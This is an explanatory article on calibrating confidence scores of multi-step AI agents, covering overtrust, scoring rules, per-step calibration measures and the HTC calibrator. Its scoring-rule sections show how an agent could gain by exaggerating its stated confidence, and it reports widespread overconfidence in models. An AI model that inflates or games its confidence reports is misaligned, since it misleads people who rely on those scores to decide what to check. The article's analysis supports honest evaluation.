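# Confidence scores for AI agents: calibration and the risk of overtrust

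## What a confidence score for an AI agent is

A confidence score for an AI agent is a number from 0 to 1 that estimates the probability that the agent's run has succeeded. An agent here means a language model that works on a task in several steps, using tools and reacting to their results. For example, an analyst might ask an agent for a company's net debt at the end of last year. The agent searches the web, opens two annual reports, does the subtraction in Python, and returns a figure with a score of 0.9. The analyst can then send the figure on or spend twenty minutes checking it.

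If the 0.9 is accurate, one in ten figures with that score is wrong. Suppose a check costs $20 of the analyst's time and always finds the error, while a wrong figure that slips through costs $100. Skipping the check then loses 0.1 × $100 = $10 on average, which is less than the check costs, so the analyst should send the figure on. But if figures with that score are right only 70% of the time, skipping the check loses $30 on average, and the analyst should check the figure. The analyst therefore needs to know how often figures this agent scored at 0.9 have turned out to be right.

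*Agentic Confidence Calibration* (Zhang, Xiong and Wu, 2026) describes an agent as a rule for choosing the next action from the history so far. An action can be a search, a piece of code or a stretch of written reasoning. The environment carries out the action and returns an observation, which is added to the history. The trajectory is the full record of one run, with its actions, tool results and final answer. The success label *y* is 1 if the run did the task and 0 if it did not. The label can come from a unit test, a known answer, a human grader or a second model.

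Calibration is agreement between scores and success rates. Guo, Pleiss and colleagues (2017), in *On Calibration of Modern Neural Networks*, put it this way for single predictions: of 100 predictions with confidence 0.8, 80 should be correct. For an agent with score *c*, perfect calibration means

Pr(*y* = 1 | *c* = *p*) = *p* for every value *p* that the score takes.

Calibration is a property of a collection of runs. The analyst's one figure is either right or wrong, and no single outcome can show that 0.9 was a bad score. *Calibration as a First-Class Criterion in LLM Evaluation* (Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense, 2026) gives the example of a model that always gives a score of 0.7 and is correct 70% of the time. The model is perfectly calibrated, but its scores don't help the analyst choose which figures to check. To be useful for that, a score also needs discrimination, meaning that it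 ranks runs that succeed above runs that fail.

Overconfidence is the average score minus the actual success rate. Overtrust is a person relying on a system more than its performance warrants in a particular case. An analyst who checks everything does not overtrust the agent, however overconfident it is. Overtrust is also possible when the agent is perfectly calibrated. If an error in a figure scored 0.9 would cost $1,000 instead of $100, skipping the check loses $100 on average. An analyst who accepts that figure unchecked because 0.9 sounds high is overtrusting the agent, even though the score is correct.

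### Where the score comes from

The easiest way to get a confidence score is to have the model write a number along with its answer, which is called its stated confidence. This requires only the model's text output, so it works with any commercial model. Sánchez (2026), in *Clean Scores, Buried Evidence, and Confident Wrong*, used this method to audit agents that searched financial documents with command-line tools. Each agent had to return an answer, a confidence from 0 to 100 and a list of the files it relied on. The weakness of this method is that the number is also generated text. Lin, Lan and colleagues (2026), in their survey *Uncertainty Quantification for LLM Agents*, point out that it may be right on average without reflecting the model's internal state on a particular input.

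A language model also assigns a probability to each token, or piece of text, that it produces. Multiplying these gives the probability of the whole answer. Because the product shrinks as the answer grows, researchers usually average the logarithms (the "logprobs") instead. The model computes token probabilities on every run, but many providers do not release them. *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs* (2025) reports that 23% of the reachable endpoints on OpenRouter, a gateway to more than 500 models, returned them on request. According to OpenAI's developer guide, *Using GPT-6*, they are available only with reasoning switched off, which is not possible in GPT-6 Astra or GPT-6.1 Sol. Anthropic has never released any, according to O'Reilly's *Don't Blame the Model*. Google has released the 20 highest at each position, although a developer's post on its forum, *Missing logprobs support in the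 newest Gemini models*, reports that Gemini 3.1 Pro and 3.6 Flash return none.

Even when token probabilities are available, they don't quite measure a model's confidence in its answer. "Paris" and "It's Paris" are the same answer, but the model splits the probability between them. Reasoning distorts these probabilities further. Michael, BenShushan and colleagues (2026) observed in *Confidence Calibration in Large Language Models* that once a model has written "the answer should be C" in its reasoning, the probability of the final C mostly reflects that earlier sentence.

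A third method is to run the agent several times and count agreement. If seven of ten runs return the same figure, the score is 0.7. This again needs only text, but it multiplies the cost by the number of runs. In Sánchez's audit, one run of GPT-5.6 Sol through the full document collection cost about 30 cents, so a score from ten runs would cost about $3 per question. The method is unsuitable where the agent acts on the world, for example by sending an email. The runs can also agree on a wrong answer, for example if all ten open the same outdated report. Scoring single actions as well as final answers also requires a way to decide when two actions are the same. Lin and colleagues note that two different database queries may return the same result, while two identical calls to a web service may return different ones.

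The remaining source is a calibrator, a small separate model trained on recorded runs. Zhang and colleagues reduce each trajectory to 48 features, such as how the token probabilities rise and fall from step to step, and fit a logistic regression that turns them into a score. A calibrator needs trajectories labeled as successes or failures, plus access to the data behind its features, which for Zhang and colleagues means token probabilities. It can also be wrong independently of the agent's own confidence, so *Testing-Driven Reliability Audit of Trajectory-Based Early Outcome Prediction for LLM Agents* (2026) tests whether such a predictor stays calibrated on a new agent.

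### Temperature scaling

A standard correction for single answers is temperature scaling, which Guo and colleagues introduced for image and text classifiers. A classifier gives each possible answer a raw number, called a logit, and a fixed formula turns the logits into probabilities. Temperature scaling divides every logit by the same number, the temperature *T*, before applying the formula. A *T* above 1 makes the probabilities more even, and a *T* below 1 does the opposite.

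With only two outcomes, success and failure, this amounts to raising the odds to the power 1/*T*. If *T* = 2, the new odds are the square root of the old, so a score of 0.9 (odds of 9 to 1) becomes 0.75 (odds of 3 to 1). A score of 0.99 drops to about 0.91, and 0.5 does not change. To find *T*, one picks the value that makes the actual outcomes most probable on labelled examples that the model did not train on. The model's answers stay the same, and so does its accuracy.

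Temperature scaling is crude but works well. Guo and colleagues used it on an image classifier with 100 categories and cut the average gap between confidence and accuracy from 16.5 percentage points to 1.3. However, they assumed that the examples used for fitting come from the same distribution as the model's later inputs.

In its two-outcome form, temperature scaling cannot move a score from above 0.5 to below it, so it cannot calibrate an agent that reports 0.9 on tasks where it nearly always fails. This probably explains part of what Zhang and colleagues found when they applied temperature scaling to the token probabilities of an agent's last step. The average gap between score and success rate fell from 0.42 to 0.14 on GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions, but only from 0.69 to 0.44 on the much harder Humanity's Last Exam. A single temperature also cannot separate two runs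 that both end at 0.9 when one of them went wrong at the second step, because it adjusts only the final score.

### Why agents are harder than single answers

Suppose the analyst's agent opened the report for the wrong year. The code can still run and the subtraction can still be correct. The last step only copies a number into a sentence, so it gives the model no reason for doubt. Zhang and colleagues describe such an early mistake as poisoning the rest of the run, and it is why confidence at the final step tends to be too high. Averaging confidence over all steps does not solve this either. *Agentic Uncertainty Quantification* (2026) points out that one failed step often ruins the whole run, however high the confidence in the others.

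The obvious fix, scoring every step and multiplying the scores, can give a badly wrong score for the whole run even when each step's score is perfectly calibrated. Twenty steps that each succeed 95% of the time give a run that succeeds 36% of the time if the steps fail independently and the agent never repairs an error, but neither condition is safe to assume. Lin and colleagues illustrate the problem with a two-step run that depends on one toss of a fair coin. If both steps succeed only on heads, a score of 0.5 for each step is perfectly calibrated and the product is 0.25, but the run succeeds half the time. If the first step succeeds only on heads and the second only on tails, the step scores are still perfectly calibrated and the product is still 0.25, but the run never succeeds.

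Tools introduce their own errors, such as when a search returns a stale page or a service times out. They also change how confident the model is. In *The Confidence Dichotomy*, Xuan, Zeng and colleagues (2026) compared a small model, Qwen2.5-3B, with and without tools, using only questions it got wrong in every setup. On factual questions, its average confidence in these wrong answers rose from 0.88 without tools to 0.95 after training to use web search. On competition mathematics, it fell from 0.97 to 0.87 after training to run code. They attribute the rise to noise in search results and the fall to the definite feedback from a code interpreter. That may well be right, but they tested search only on factual questions and code only on mathematics, so the subject could explain some of the difference. Even 0.87 is high for answers that are all wrong. The analyst's agent uses both tools, and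 the experiment doesn't show which effect would be stronger.

Labels are also harder to collect for agents. Guo and colleagues could set aside 5,000 labelled images to fit a temperature. Each labelled trajectory requires a complete run of the agent, including its tool calls, and then a verdict, and Zhang and colleagues compared their calibrator with rival methods on sets of 100 to 400. Some verdicts are also mistaken. Sánchez found that the automatic grader in his audit had failed correct answers because they gave a date or a sum of money in a form missing from its list. Accepting the missing forms would change 46 of nearly 1,500 verdicts from wrong to right. Failing correct answers makes an agent look more overconfident than it is.

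### How good current models' own confidence is

Overconfidence is common in 2026 tests, but its size varies widely. In Sánchez's audit of only 41 questions, GPT-5.6 Sol's stated confidence was about 98%, but it was right about 82% of the time. Claude Fable 5 was close to calibrated on its most confident answers. *Does a Frontier Large Language Model Know What It Can Solve?* (Khaitan, Ortega and colleagues, 2026) tested GPT-5.6 Sol Ultra on 87 open mathematical conjectures that the model had picked as promising. Its predicted chance of solving them averaged 62%, but it solved 10%.

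Difficulty explains a good part of that spread. Michael and colleagues tested 11 models from 2024 and 2025 on six sets of questions and found an average confidence of 88% and an accuracy of 79%. One of the sets, LifeEval, varies only the difficulty. Each question gives a person's sex and minimum age, and the model guesses the age at death and the probability that this guess is within 1, 5, 10 or 20 years of the truth. United States life tables provide the real probability. The models gave 34% for the one-year margin, where the real figure was 10%, and 81% for the twenty-year margin, where it was 92%. Their confidence changed much less with difficulty than their accuracy did, so they were overconfident on hard questions and underconfident on easy ones. Psychologists have long seen the same pattern in people and call it the hard-easy effect. The five reasoning models in the test, which work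 through a problem at length before answering, came much closer to the real probabilities than the other six.

A model therefore has no fixed amount of overconfidence that a user could look up once and subtract. Developers also seldom publish calibration figures. Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense checked the technical reports of nine recent model families, including GPT-5.5 and Claude Sonnet 4.6, and found no calibration results in any of them.

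### Three views on what to do about it

Zhang and colleagues hold that a calibrator can be added to an existing agent by fitting a small model to records of its runs, without changing the agent. Xuan and colleagues want the agent to learn to judge its own chances of success, through training that rewards accurate confidence as well as correct answers. A more sceptical view is that good calibration can hide failures that don't show up in the score's inputs, so that the scores are right on average while one kind of run keeps failing despite scores of 0.9.

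## How the calibration of an agent's confidence is measured

All three views include claims about how well calibrated an agent's scores are. Researchers support such claims with a few standard measures, which often give conflicting results because each rewards something different.

### Expected calibration error

Few runs receive exactly the same score, so researchers check calibration by sorting the runs into bins of similar scores, for example 0 to 0.1, 0.1 to 0.2 and so on. The expected calibration error (ECE) takes the gap between the average score and the success rate in each bin, and averages these gaps over all runs:

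ECE = Σₘ (*n*ₘ / *N*) × |*s*ₘ − *c*ₘ|

Here *N* is the number of runs, *n*ₘ the number in bin *m*, *s*ₘ their success rate and *c*ₘ their average score. An ECE of 0.1 means the scores are off by 10 percentage points on average.

A reliability diagram plots the same comparison. Each bin is a point, with its average score on the horizontal axis and its success rate on the vertical axis. If the score is perfectly calibrated, all the points lie on the diagonal. Points below the diagonal indicate overconfidence, and points above it indicate underconfidence. The ECE is the average vertical distance from the points to the diagonal, weighted by the number of runs in each bin. It doesn't show the direction of the error, which matters to the analyst because overconfidence lets wrong figures through, while underconfidence only leads to unnecessary checks.

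### The Brier score and AUROC

Glenn Brier proposed the Brier score in 1950 for weather forecasts. It is the mean squared difference between the score *c* and the success label *y* (1 or 0):

Brier score = (1 / *N*) Σᵢ (*c*ᵢ − *y*ᵢ)²

The Brier score averages the squared difference between each run's confidence score and its outcome, which is 1 for success and 0 for failure. For a run scored 0.9, the squared difference is 0.01 if it succeeds and 0.81 if it fails. A lower Brier score is better, and calculating it doesn't require grouping runs into bins.

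The Brier score is a proper scoring rule, which means that a forecaster gets the best average score by reporting the true probability. Suppose a run has a 70% chance of success and the agent reports *p*. The expected Brier score is 0.7(1 − *p*)² + 0.3*p*², which equals (*p* − 0.7)² + 0.21 and is smallest at *p* = 0.7. Some plausible measures lack this property. If the score used the absolute difference between *p* and the outcome instead of the squared difference, reporting 0.7 would give an average score of 0.42 and reporting 1 would give 0.3, so the agent would get a better score by exaggerating its confidence.

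Another proper rule is the log score, the logarithm of the probability that the forecaster gave to what happened. It penalizes confident mistakes much more severely. A failed run given a confidence of 0.99 receives a penalty of 4.6 points, and one given exactly 1 receives an infinite penalty. Proper rules can also serve as rewards in training. Hathidara (2026) used this approach in *Can an Agent Learn to Predict Its Own Failure?* and cut the ECE of an agent's step-by-step confidence from 0.42 to below 0.12.

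A single Brier score mixes several things together. Lin and colleagues describe a way to separate them that Allan Murphy published in 1973. If one groups the runs by score, then

Brier score = calibration error − resolution + base-rate uncertainty

The calibration error is the average squared gap between a group's score and its success rate. Resolution is the average squared gap between a group's success rate and the base rate *s*, the share of all runs that succeed. It is high when the score separates runs that mostly succeed from runs that mostly fail. Base-rate uncertainty is *s*(1 − *s*), which depends only on the agent and its tasks, not on the confidence scores.

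AUROC, short for the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve, measures only discrimination. Pick one successful run and one failed run at random. AUROC is the chance that the successful run has the higher score, with ties counting half:

AUROC = Pr(*c*ᵢ > *c*ⱼ | *y*ᵢ = 1, *y*ⱼ = 0) + ½ Pr(*c*ᵢ = *c*ⱼ | *y*ᵢ = 1, *y*ⱼ = 0)

An AUROC of 1 means that every success has a higher confidence score than every failure. At 0.5, the ranking is no better than guessing, and below 0.5, failures tend to have higher scores than successes. AUROC depends only on the order of the scores, so halving every score would not change it.

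### Three scores for the same hundred runs

Suppose the analyst's agent has completed 100 runs, of which 60 succeeded. Score A is 0.6 for every run. Score B is 0.9 for 50 runs, of which 45 succeeded, and 0.3 for the other 50, of which 15 succeeded. Score C is 0.99 for the first 50 of these and 0.89 for the other 50.

The last column of the table uses the earlier costs of $20 for a check and $100 for a missed wrong figure. At those costs, the analyst should check every figure with a score below 0.8.

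| Score | On the 50 runs with 45 successes | On the 50 runs with 15 successes | ECE | Brier score | AUROC | Analyst's total cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.6 | 0.6 | 0 | 0.24 | 0.5 | $2,000 |
| B | 0.9 | 0.3 | 0 | 0.15 | 0.81 | $1,500 |
| C | 0.99 | 0.89 | 0.34 | 0.33 | 0.81 | $4,000 |

Score A is perfectly calibrated, but the analyst who uses it checks all 100 figures. Score B is just as well calibrated and saves $500 compared with A, because the analyst can send half of the figures unchecked and lose $100 each on only five of them. Score C ranks the runs exactly as B does but is by far the most expensive. Both of its values are above 0.8, so the analyst checks nothing and sends out 40 wrong figures.

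Murphy's split explains the three Brier scores. Base-rate uncertainty is 0.6 × 0.4 = 0.24 for all three. Score A has no calibration error and no resolution, so its Brier score is 0.24. Score B has a resolution of 0.09, which lowers its Brier score to 0.15. Score C has the same resolution, but its calibration error of 0.18 outweighs that gain. On a reliability diagram, A is a single point on the diagonal, B is two points on the diagonal, and C is two points below it.

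C is also easy to correct. Anyone with a record of past runs could see that runs scored 0.89 succeed 30% of the time, and replace 0.89 with 0.30. This correction can't help A, because A gives every run the same score.

Real agents come close to both extremes. Raghu, Pandey and Pandey (2026), in *Proper Scoring Rules for Agentic Uncertainty Quantification*, ran the model Gemma 4 31B on Tau2-Bench, a test of conversational agents that use tools. The agent succeeded in 44% of 201 runs but nearly always stated a confidence of 0.90, 0.95 or 1.00. They corrected these scores with Platt scaling, which fits a logistic regression to the log-odds of the scores and, unlike temperature scaling, can move a score across 0.5. The three values became 0.33, 0.34 and 0.47. The ECE fell from 0.54 to 0.08 and the Brier score from 0.53 to 0.24, while the AUROC stayed at about 0.6. Always reporting the base rate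 of 44% would have given a Brier score of 0.25, almost as good as the corrected scores. Because the original scores had little resolution, the correction turned them from something like Score C into something close to Score A.

The base rate also makes it hard to compare Brier scores between tasks. The better of the two calibrators that Zhang and colleagues tested had a Brier score of 0.21 on GPQA and a lower, better score of 0.09 on Humanity's Last Exam. But its AUROC fell from 0.71 on GPQA to 0.64 on the exam, which means it had only a modest ability to pick out the rare successes. On a test where the agent succeeds 10% of the time, a constant score of 0.1 gets a Brier score of 0.09. A low ECE is just as easy to reach on such a test, and the calibrator's ECE on the exam was 0.03.

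### How bins and sample size affect the ECE

The ECE depends on the choice of bins. Suppose one bin covers scores from 0.8 to 1. Half of its runs have a score of 0.82 and succeed 95% of the time, while the other half have a score of 0.98 and succeed 85% of the time. The average score and the success rate are both 0.9, so the bin contributes no error, even though the runs with the higher score succeed less often. If the bin is split at 0.9, each new bin has a gap of 0.13 between score and success rate. Lin and colleagues note that the number of bins, and the choice between bins of equal width and bins with equal numbers of runs, can change which method ranks best.

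Narrower bins hold fewer runs, so chance can make the ECE too high. If ten runs in a bin have a confidence and a true success rate of 70%, six or eight successes would be common, but the ECE counts the difference from seven as an error. Because the ECE uses absolute gaps, these chance differences don't cancel out across bins. With ten bins, a perfectly calibrated score spread evenly between 0 and 1 would have an ECE of about 0.10 on 100 runs, 0.04 on 500 and 0.01 on 10,000.

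Agent studies are usually at the small end of this range. Zhang and colleagues had 500 runs or fewer per benchmark and tested on a fifth of them at a time. On SimpleQA, a set of short factual questions, their two calibrators had ECEs of 0.068 and 0.075, and temperature scaling had 0.071. Differences this small are weak evidence of which method is better calibrated. The difference in Brier scores is clearer, with 0.14 and 0.15 for the calibrators and 0.18 for temperature scaling. Zhang and colleagues also drew reliability diagrams for GAIA, a test of general assistants with only 165 tasks. With ten equally full bins, each point would represent about 16 runs and could easily be 0.1 above or below the true success rate.

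### Why calibrated steps do not give a calibrated run

An agent can also give a score at every step, which could let the analyst stop a failing run early. How much stopping it would help (the "intervention advantage") is a separate question. A step score can refer to the current action or to the whole run. Even calibrated scores for single actions don't determine the chance that the whole run succeeds, as the coin example showed for two steps.

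Estimating a run's chance of success from the confidence scores of its steps can produce larger errors when the run has more steps. Suppose a run has ten steps, each step succeeds 90% of the time, and a single failed step makes the whole run fail. A score of 0.9 at every step is then perfectly calibrated, but the run's success rate depends on how the failures overlap. If all the steps fail on the same tenth of runs, 90% of runs succeed. If the steps fail independently, the success rate is 0.9¹⁰, or 35%. If each step fails on a different tenth of runs, every run contains exactly one failure and none succeed.

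If a run succeeds only when every step succeeds, its success rate is the product of each step's chance of success given that all earlier steps have succeeded. Lin and colleagues point out that these chances are difficult to estimate because the data can come only from runs without a mistake so far, and those become rarer with every step.

In ALFWorld, a text simulation of household chores such as cleaning an apple and putting it in the fridge, multiplying the success rates of single steps underestimated an agent's chance of avoiding mistakes over many steps. The simulation includes a planner that knows how many moves remain, so a step counted as wrong if it took the agent further from the goal. For the model Qwen3.5-9B, the product predicted a 49% chance of getting through 20 steps without a mistake, but the measured chance was 62%. At 50 steps, the predicted chance was 14% and the measured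 chance was 27%. The product is too pessimistic because mistakes in this setting tend to fall in the same runs.

Multiplying the agent's own stated scores can fail in the opposite direction, because moderate overconfidence at each step can leave the overall score badly miscalibrated. In a smaller experiment, Lin and colleagues had a model answer chains of four unrelated questions and counted a chain as correct only if all four answers were. The ECE was 0.16 to 0.20 for single answers and 0.36 to 0.53 for the product of the four scores. In the one condition where errors within a chain were measurably correlated, overconfidence in the single answers accounted for 0.47 of the excess, while the correlation had an effect of only 0.05. Unrelated questions leave little room for correlation, so this result may not carry over to agents whose steps build on one another.

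### Summarising a run by its last, average or lowest score

*Agentic Uncertainty Quantification* proposes three alternatives to multiplying a run's step scores: taking the last, the average or the lowest. Using the last score assumes that the agent's final judgement is decisive, and using the lowest assumes that a run is only as reliable as its weakest step. The paper reports results for a plain agent on 140 runs each in ALFWorld and WebShop, a simulated online shop. Raghu and colleagues made the same comparison on Tau2-Bench and on two sets of multi-step questions, StrategyQA and HotpotQA. The table gives the ECE followed by the AUROC.

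| Task | Last score | Average score | Lowest score |
|---|---|---|---|
| ALFWorld | 0.31 / 0.91 | 0.29 / 0.78 | 0.26 / 0.67 |
| WebShop | 0.34 / 0.86 | 0.34 / 0.76 | 0.33 / 0.61 |
| StrategyQA | 0.09 / 0.75 | 0.13 / 0.72 | 0.31 / 0.68 |
| HotpotQA | 0.41 / 0.55 | 0.35 / 0.56 | 0.28 / 0.56 |
| Tau2-Bench | 0.56 / 0.54 | 0.55 / 0.63 | 0.51 / 0.61 |

No single way of summarizing an agent's scores is best on every task. Taking the lowest score gives the best ECE on four of the five tasks, probably mostly because it lowers the confidence of overconfident agents, rather than because it finds the weakest step. On StrategyQA, where the agent succeeded 84% of the time, taking the lowest score tripled the ECE to 0.31. Overconfidence alone could contribute at most 0.16 there, since no score can exceed 1, so much of the error must come from scores that are now too low.

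The last score ranks runs best in ALFWorld, WebShop and StrategyQA. In ALFWorld and WebShop, this is probably because the agent can often see by the end whether it has reached its goal. The last score is therefore useful for deciding whether to accept a result, but it comes too late to prevent a failure. In the ALFWorld runs of Lin and colleagues, the first wrong step came about a third of the way through a run for Qwen3.5-9B and a fifth for Llama-3.1-8B. Both models stated a confidence of about 0.85 in that step. At most one in ten of the runs with a wrong step succeeded.

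### Calibration at every checkpoint

To find out whether an agent can give a useful warning earlier, Lin and colleagues ask it at every step for the chance that the whole run will succeed. They call their measure the trajectory-checkpoint expected calibration error, or TC-ECE. It collects the scores from all checkpoints of all runs, pairs each score with the final outcome of its run, sorts the pairs into bins and computes the ECE as before:

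TC-ECE = Σₘ (*n*ₘ / *n*) × |*s*ₘ − *c*ₘ|

Now *n* is the total number of checkpoints, *n*ₘ is the number in bin *m*, *c*ₘ is the average score of the checkpoints in that bin, and *s*ₘ is the share of those checkpoints that come from successful runs. The rule for choosing checkpoints must not depend on the score. The measure needs only the outcome of each run, not labels for single steps. A run with 40 checkpoints counts 40 times, so Lin and colleagues also report a version that gives every run the same weight.

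Qwen2.5-32B and Gemini 3.1 Pro answered the same 300 HotpotQA questions, taking at most six steps per question. Qwen3.5-9B did 512 runs in ALFWorld and Llama-3.1-8B did 416, each lasting up to 50 steps. The table shows the average stated chance of success minus the actual success rate, so a positive number means overconfidence. For ALFWorld, "early" means the first ten steps and "late" the last ten.

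| Agent and task | Success rate | Early gap | Late gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-32B, HotpotQA | 66% | −0.10 | +0.29 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro, HotpotQA | 72% | +0.25 | +0.61 |
| Qwen3.5-9B, ALFWorld | 51% | −0.12 | +0.42 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, ALFWorld | 32% | +0.30 | +0.83 |

All four agents became more overconfident as their runs went on. Gemini's late figure is based on only 13 checkpoints, but the ALFWorld figures are based on many more. Much of the increase occurs because harder tasks take longer and so make up more of the runs still going late. For Qwen3.5-9B, the easiest type of household task took 16 steps on average and succeeded 97% of the time, while the hardest took 46 steps and succeeded 14% of the time. A run still going at step 45 will therefore probably fail. A calibrated agent would lower its estimate as the steps ran out, but these agents lowered theirs far too little.

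Pooling all checkpoints can hide this drift. Qwen2.5-32B had a TC-ECE of 0.125 on HotpotQA, which seems moderate, but its estimates were 17 percentage points too low at the first step and 32 points too high at the sixth, and these errors partly cancelled out. When Lin and colleagues fitted a single correction curve to the scores from all steps, the pooled TC-ECE dropped to 0.028, but the late overconfidence remained almost unchanged.

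To detect such drift, Lin and colleagues recommend reporting the signed gap in the table for each step. It needs far less data than a separate ECE for each step, and it shows the direction of the error. This agent's highest per-step ECE was 2.3 times the pooled ECE, but small samples alone can produce a similar ratio. When Lin and colleagues simulated a predictor that was perfectly calibrated at every step, on the same number of checkpoints, the typical ratio was 2.2.

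In ALFWorld, a baseline that uses only the number of steps taken so far separated successful runs from failed ones much better than the agents' stated confidence did. The baseline's AUROC was 0.76 for Qwen3.5-9B, against 0.53 for the agent's stated confidence. For Llama-3.1-8B it was 0.77 against 0.29, which means that the agent tended to be more confident at checkpoints of runs that later failed. The step count is less informative on HotpotQA, where most runs end after about three steps. There, Gemini's stated confidence ranked runs better than the step count did, though it was far worse calibrated. Qwen2.5-32B's stated confidence had a slightly higher AUROC than the step count, 0.59 against 0.56, but the difference could be due to chance.

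Stated confidence therefore did not consistently beat a step counter. Lin and colleagues fitted the step counter to labelled runs but did not fit the agents' estimates, which explains the counter's better calibration but does little to explain its better ranking. When they fitted Llama's estimates in the same way, the TC-ECE fell below 0.001 but the AUROC rose only to 0.50, because the correction had flattened all the estimates to nearly the same number, as with Score A. The step counter may mostly separate easy tasks from hard ones rather than predict how a particular attempt will end. Three of the four models are also fairly small, and the only frontier model did the short task, so these experiments leave open how well a current frontier agent would do over 50 steps.

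A baseline of this kind must use only what is known at the time. Lin and colleagues also tried one that used each run's final length, which is unknown until the run ends, and its AUROC on HotpotQA rose from 0.56 to 0.65. Runs of exactly three steps succeeded 77% of the time and runs that reached the limit 13%, so the final length is a strong clue to the outcome.

### A score that rewards the true probability at each step

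The Brier score rewards honest confidence scores when each run has only one. Raghu and colleagues show that this can fail when a run has many scores that are first combined into one. Their target for the score at each step is the true chance of success, meaning how often the same agent would succeed if restarted many times from that exact point.

Suppose the analyst's agent has a 50% chance of success after opening the first annual report. The second report is equally likely to contain the number it needs, which raises the chance to 70%, or to lack it, which lowers the chance to 30%. An honest agent gives a confidence score of 0.5 and then 0.7 or 0.3. If the run's overall score is the average of the two, it is 0.6 or 0.4, always 0.1 away from the true chance at the end. An agent that exaggerates its second score to 0.9 or 0.1 gets an average of exactly 0.7 or 0.3. Its expected Brier score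 is 0.21, which is better than the honest agent's 0.22.

The other summaries have similar faults. If the lowest score is used, an agent can gain by reporting 1 at the first step so that only its second report counts. It then also gets 0.21, while an honest agent gets 0.23. If the last score is used, an honest agent does as well as any other, but its first report has no effect on the result. ECE and AUROC do not ensure honesty either, since a constant score can have an ECE of zero and AUROC depends only on how the scores are ranked.

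Raghu and colleagues therefore propose the Trajectory Proper Score (TPS), which grades every step before adding anything up:

TPS = Σₜ *w*ₜ × *S*(*F*ₜ, *y*)

*F*ₜ is the chance of success that the agent reports at step *t*, and *y* is the final outcome of the run. *S* is any proper scoring rule, such as the log score or the negative squared error, with its sign chosen so that higher is better. The weights *w*ₜ add up to 1. Because each step has its own proper score and every weight is positive, an agent gets the best expected total only by reporting the true chance at every step. In the example, with equal weights, the average squared error is 0.23 for the honest agent, 0.25 for the agent that exaggerates at the second step, and 0.36 for the one that starts by reporting 1.

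On Tau2-Bench, Platt scaling improved the log version of TPS by 5.67 points while the AUROC barely moved. Raghu, Pandey and Pandey's companion paper, *Evaluator Failure Modes in Agentic Uncertainty Quantification*, presents this as a practical danger, because an agent's confidence scores can pass the usual tests and still be badly wrong for deciding when to hand a task to a person. The warning is fair, but the size of the improvement depends heavily on the log score. The agent often reported a confidence of 1.00 on runs that failed, for which the log penalty is infinite. Raghu and colleagues cap confidence at 0.999999, which reduces the penalty to about 14 points, and a lower cap would have made the improvement much smaller. Measured by squared error, Platt scaling reduced the error from 0.54 to 0.24, compared with 0.25 for always predicting the base rate.

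The proof also assumes that the weights are fixed in advance, but in the experiments Raghu and colleagues adjust them to the length of each run, which is unknown until the run ends. Suppose half of all runs succeed after three steps and the other half fail after nine. At the first step, the true chance that a run will succeed is 50%. Their standard weights, which favour early steps, give the first step a weight of 0.5 in a three-step run and 0.2 in a nine-step run. Successes then count two and a half times as much as failures at that step, so the agent gets its best expected score by reporting 71%. Weights that depend only on the step number would avoid this. The plain Brier score over all checkpoints, which Lin and colleagues recommend reporting alongside TC-ECE, also avoids it because it weights every checkpoint equally.

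With TC-ECE, an error at an early step can cancel an opposite error at a late one. TPS prevents this by counting every step's error against the agent, but it does not show at which step the agent is wrong or in which direction. Finding that out still requires the gap at each step.

All of these measures require an outcome for every run, and long runs often have none. Of 500 WebShop runs by Raghu and colleagues, 192 stopped because the agent produced output the software could not read, 145 reached the 30-step limit, and only 163 ended with an outcome. The runs that reached the limit were three times as long as the finished ones, but the agent's average stated confidence was almost the same in both groups. An evaluation that uses only finished runs therefore leaves out many of the cases where a warning would have been most useful.

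Raghu and colleagues offer two ways to include the runs that reached the limit. The exact method estimates each run's chance of success at the point where it stopped, for example by continuing it many times. The simple method counts each of these runs as a failure, which they regard as a pessimistic approximation. They exclude the 192 unreadable runs from both methods, arguing that bad output is itself a sign of trouble and not an outside interruption. Lin and colleagues counted HotpotQA runs without an answer as failures. That is the sensible choice for the analyst, who should count unreadable runs as failures too, since an agent that stops without producing a figure has not completed its task.

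## The view that a calibrator can be added to an existing agent

Taking the last, average or lowest score of a run discards most of the record. A calibrator can use more of it without changing the agent. That matters to the analyst, who cannot retrain a commercial model but could collect a few hundred past runs and check which ones gave the right figure. Zhang and colleagues make the strongest case for this approach with Holistic Trajectory Calibration (HTC), presented at the machine learning conference ICML 2026. They compare the method to checking a student's working instead of grading only the final answer.

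### How HTC turns a run into a score

HTC starts from the model's token probabilities during the run. For each step *t*, it averages the probability of the most likely token at every position to get a step confidence *x*ₜ. It then computes 48 features in four families from this and similar quantities. In the table, *S* is the number of steps, and *μ*ₜ and *σ*ₜ are the mean and standard deviation of the token confidences within step *t*.

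| Family | Features | What they measure | Examples |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dynamics | 19 | How confidence changes between steps | Mean and standard deviation of *x*ₜ₊₁ − *x*ₜ |
| Position | 14 | The first and last steps | *x*₁ and *x*ₛ (the last step's confidence) |
| Stability | 10 | How even confidence is within steps | Average of *σ*ₜ / *μ*ₜ |
| Structure | 5 | The length of the run | *S* / 10, average tokens per step |

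Suppose the analyst's agent finds a report, reads it and writes its answer, with step confidences of 0.95, 0.70 and 0.96. The changes between steps are −0.25 and +0.26, and their standard deviation is 0.255. In a steadier run with confidences of 0.95, 0.95 and 0.96, the standard deviation of the changes is 0.005. Both runs end at 0.96, so a score based only on the last step is the same for both, but their dynamics features differ.

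A logistic regression combines the features into a score:

*c* = 1 / (1 + e^−(*b* + Σⱼ *w*ⱼ*f*ⱼ))

Here *f*ⱼ is the value of feature *j*, *w*ⱼ is its weight and *b* is a constant. Fitting the regression means choosing the weights that make the recorded successes and failures most probable. With 48 weights and only a few hundred runs, the regression would partly fit chance patterns, so Zhang and colleagues add a penalty for large weights. One version, HTC-Full, penalizes the sum of the squared weights and keeps every feature. The other, HTC-Reduced, penalizes the sum of the weights' absolute values, which sets many weights to exactly zero and so drops those features. On average, HTC-Reduced kept about 5 features on GAIA and 23 on GPQA.

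Computing the features of a 2,000-token run takes less than 10 milliseconds on an ordinary processor, and fitting the regression takes less than a second. Zhang and colleagues compared HTC with five more flexible models on SimpleQA, including two neural networks that read the raw token probabilities. With 100 to 400 runs to learn from, HTC had a lower average error than any of them, and its results varied much less.

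### Why the whole run should help

In theory, the best possible rule based on all 48 features of the whole run has an expected Brier score at least as good as that of the best rule based only on the last step's confidence. That confidence is one of the 48 features, so any rule that uses it alone can also be used when all 48 are available.

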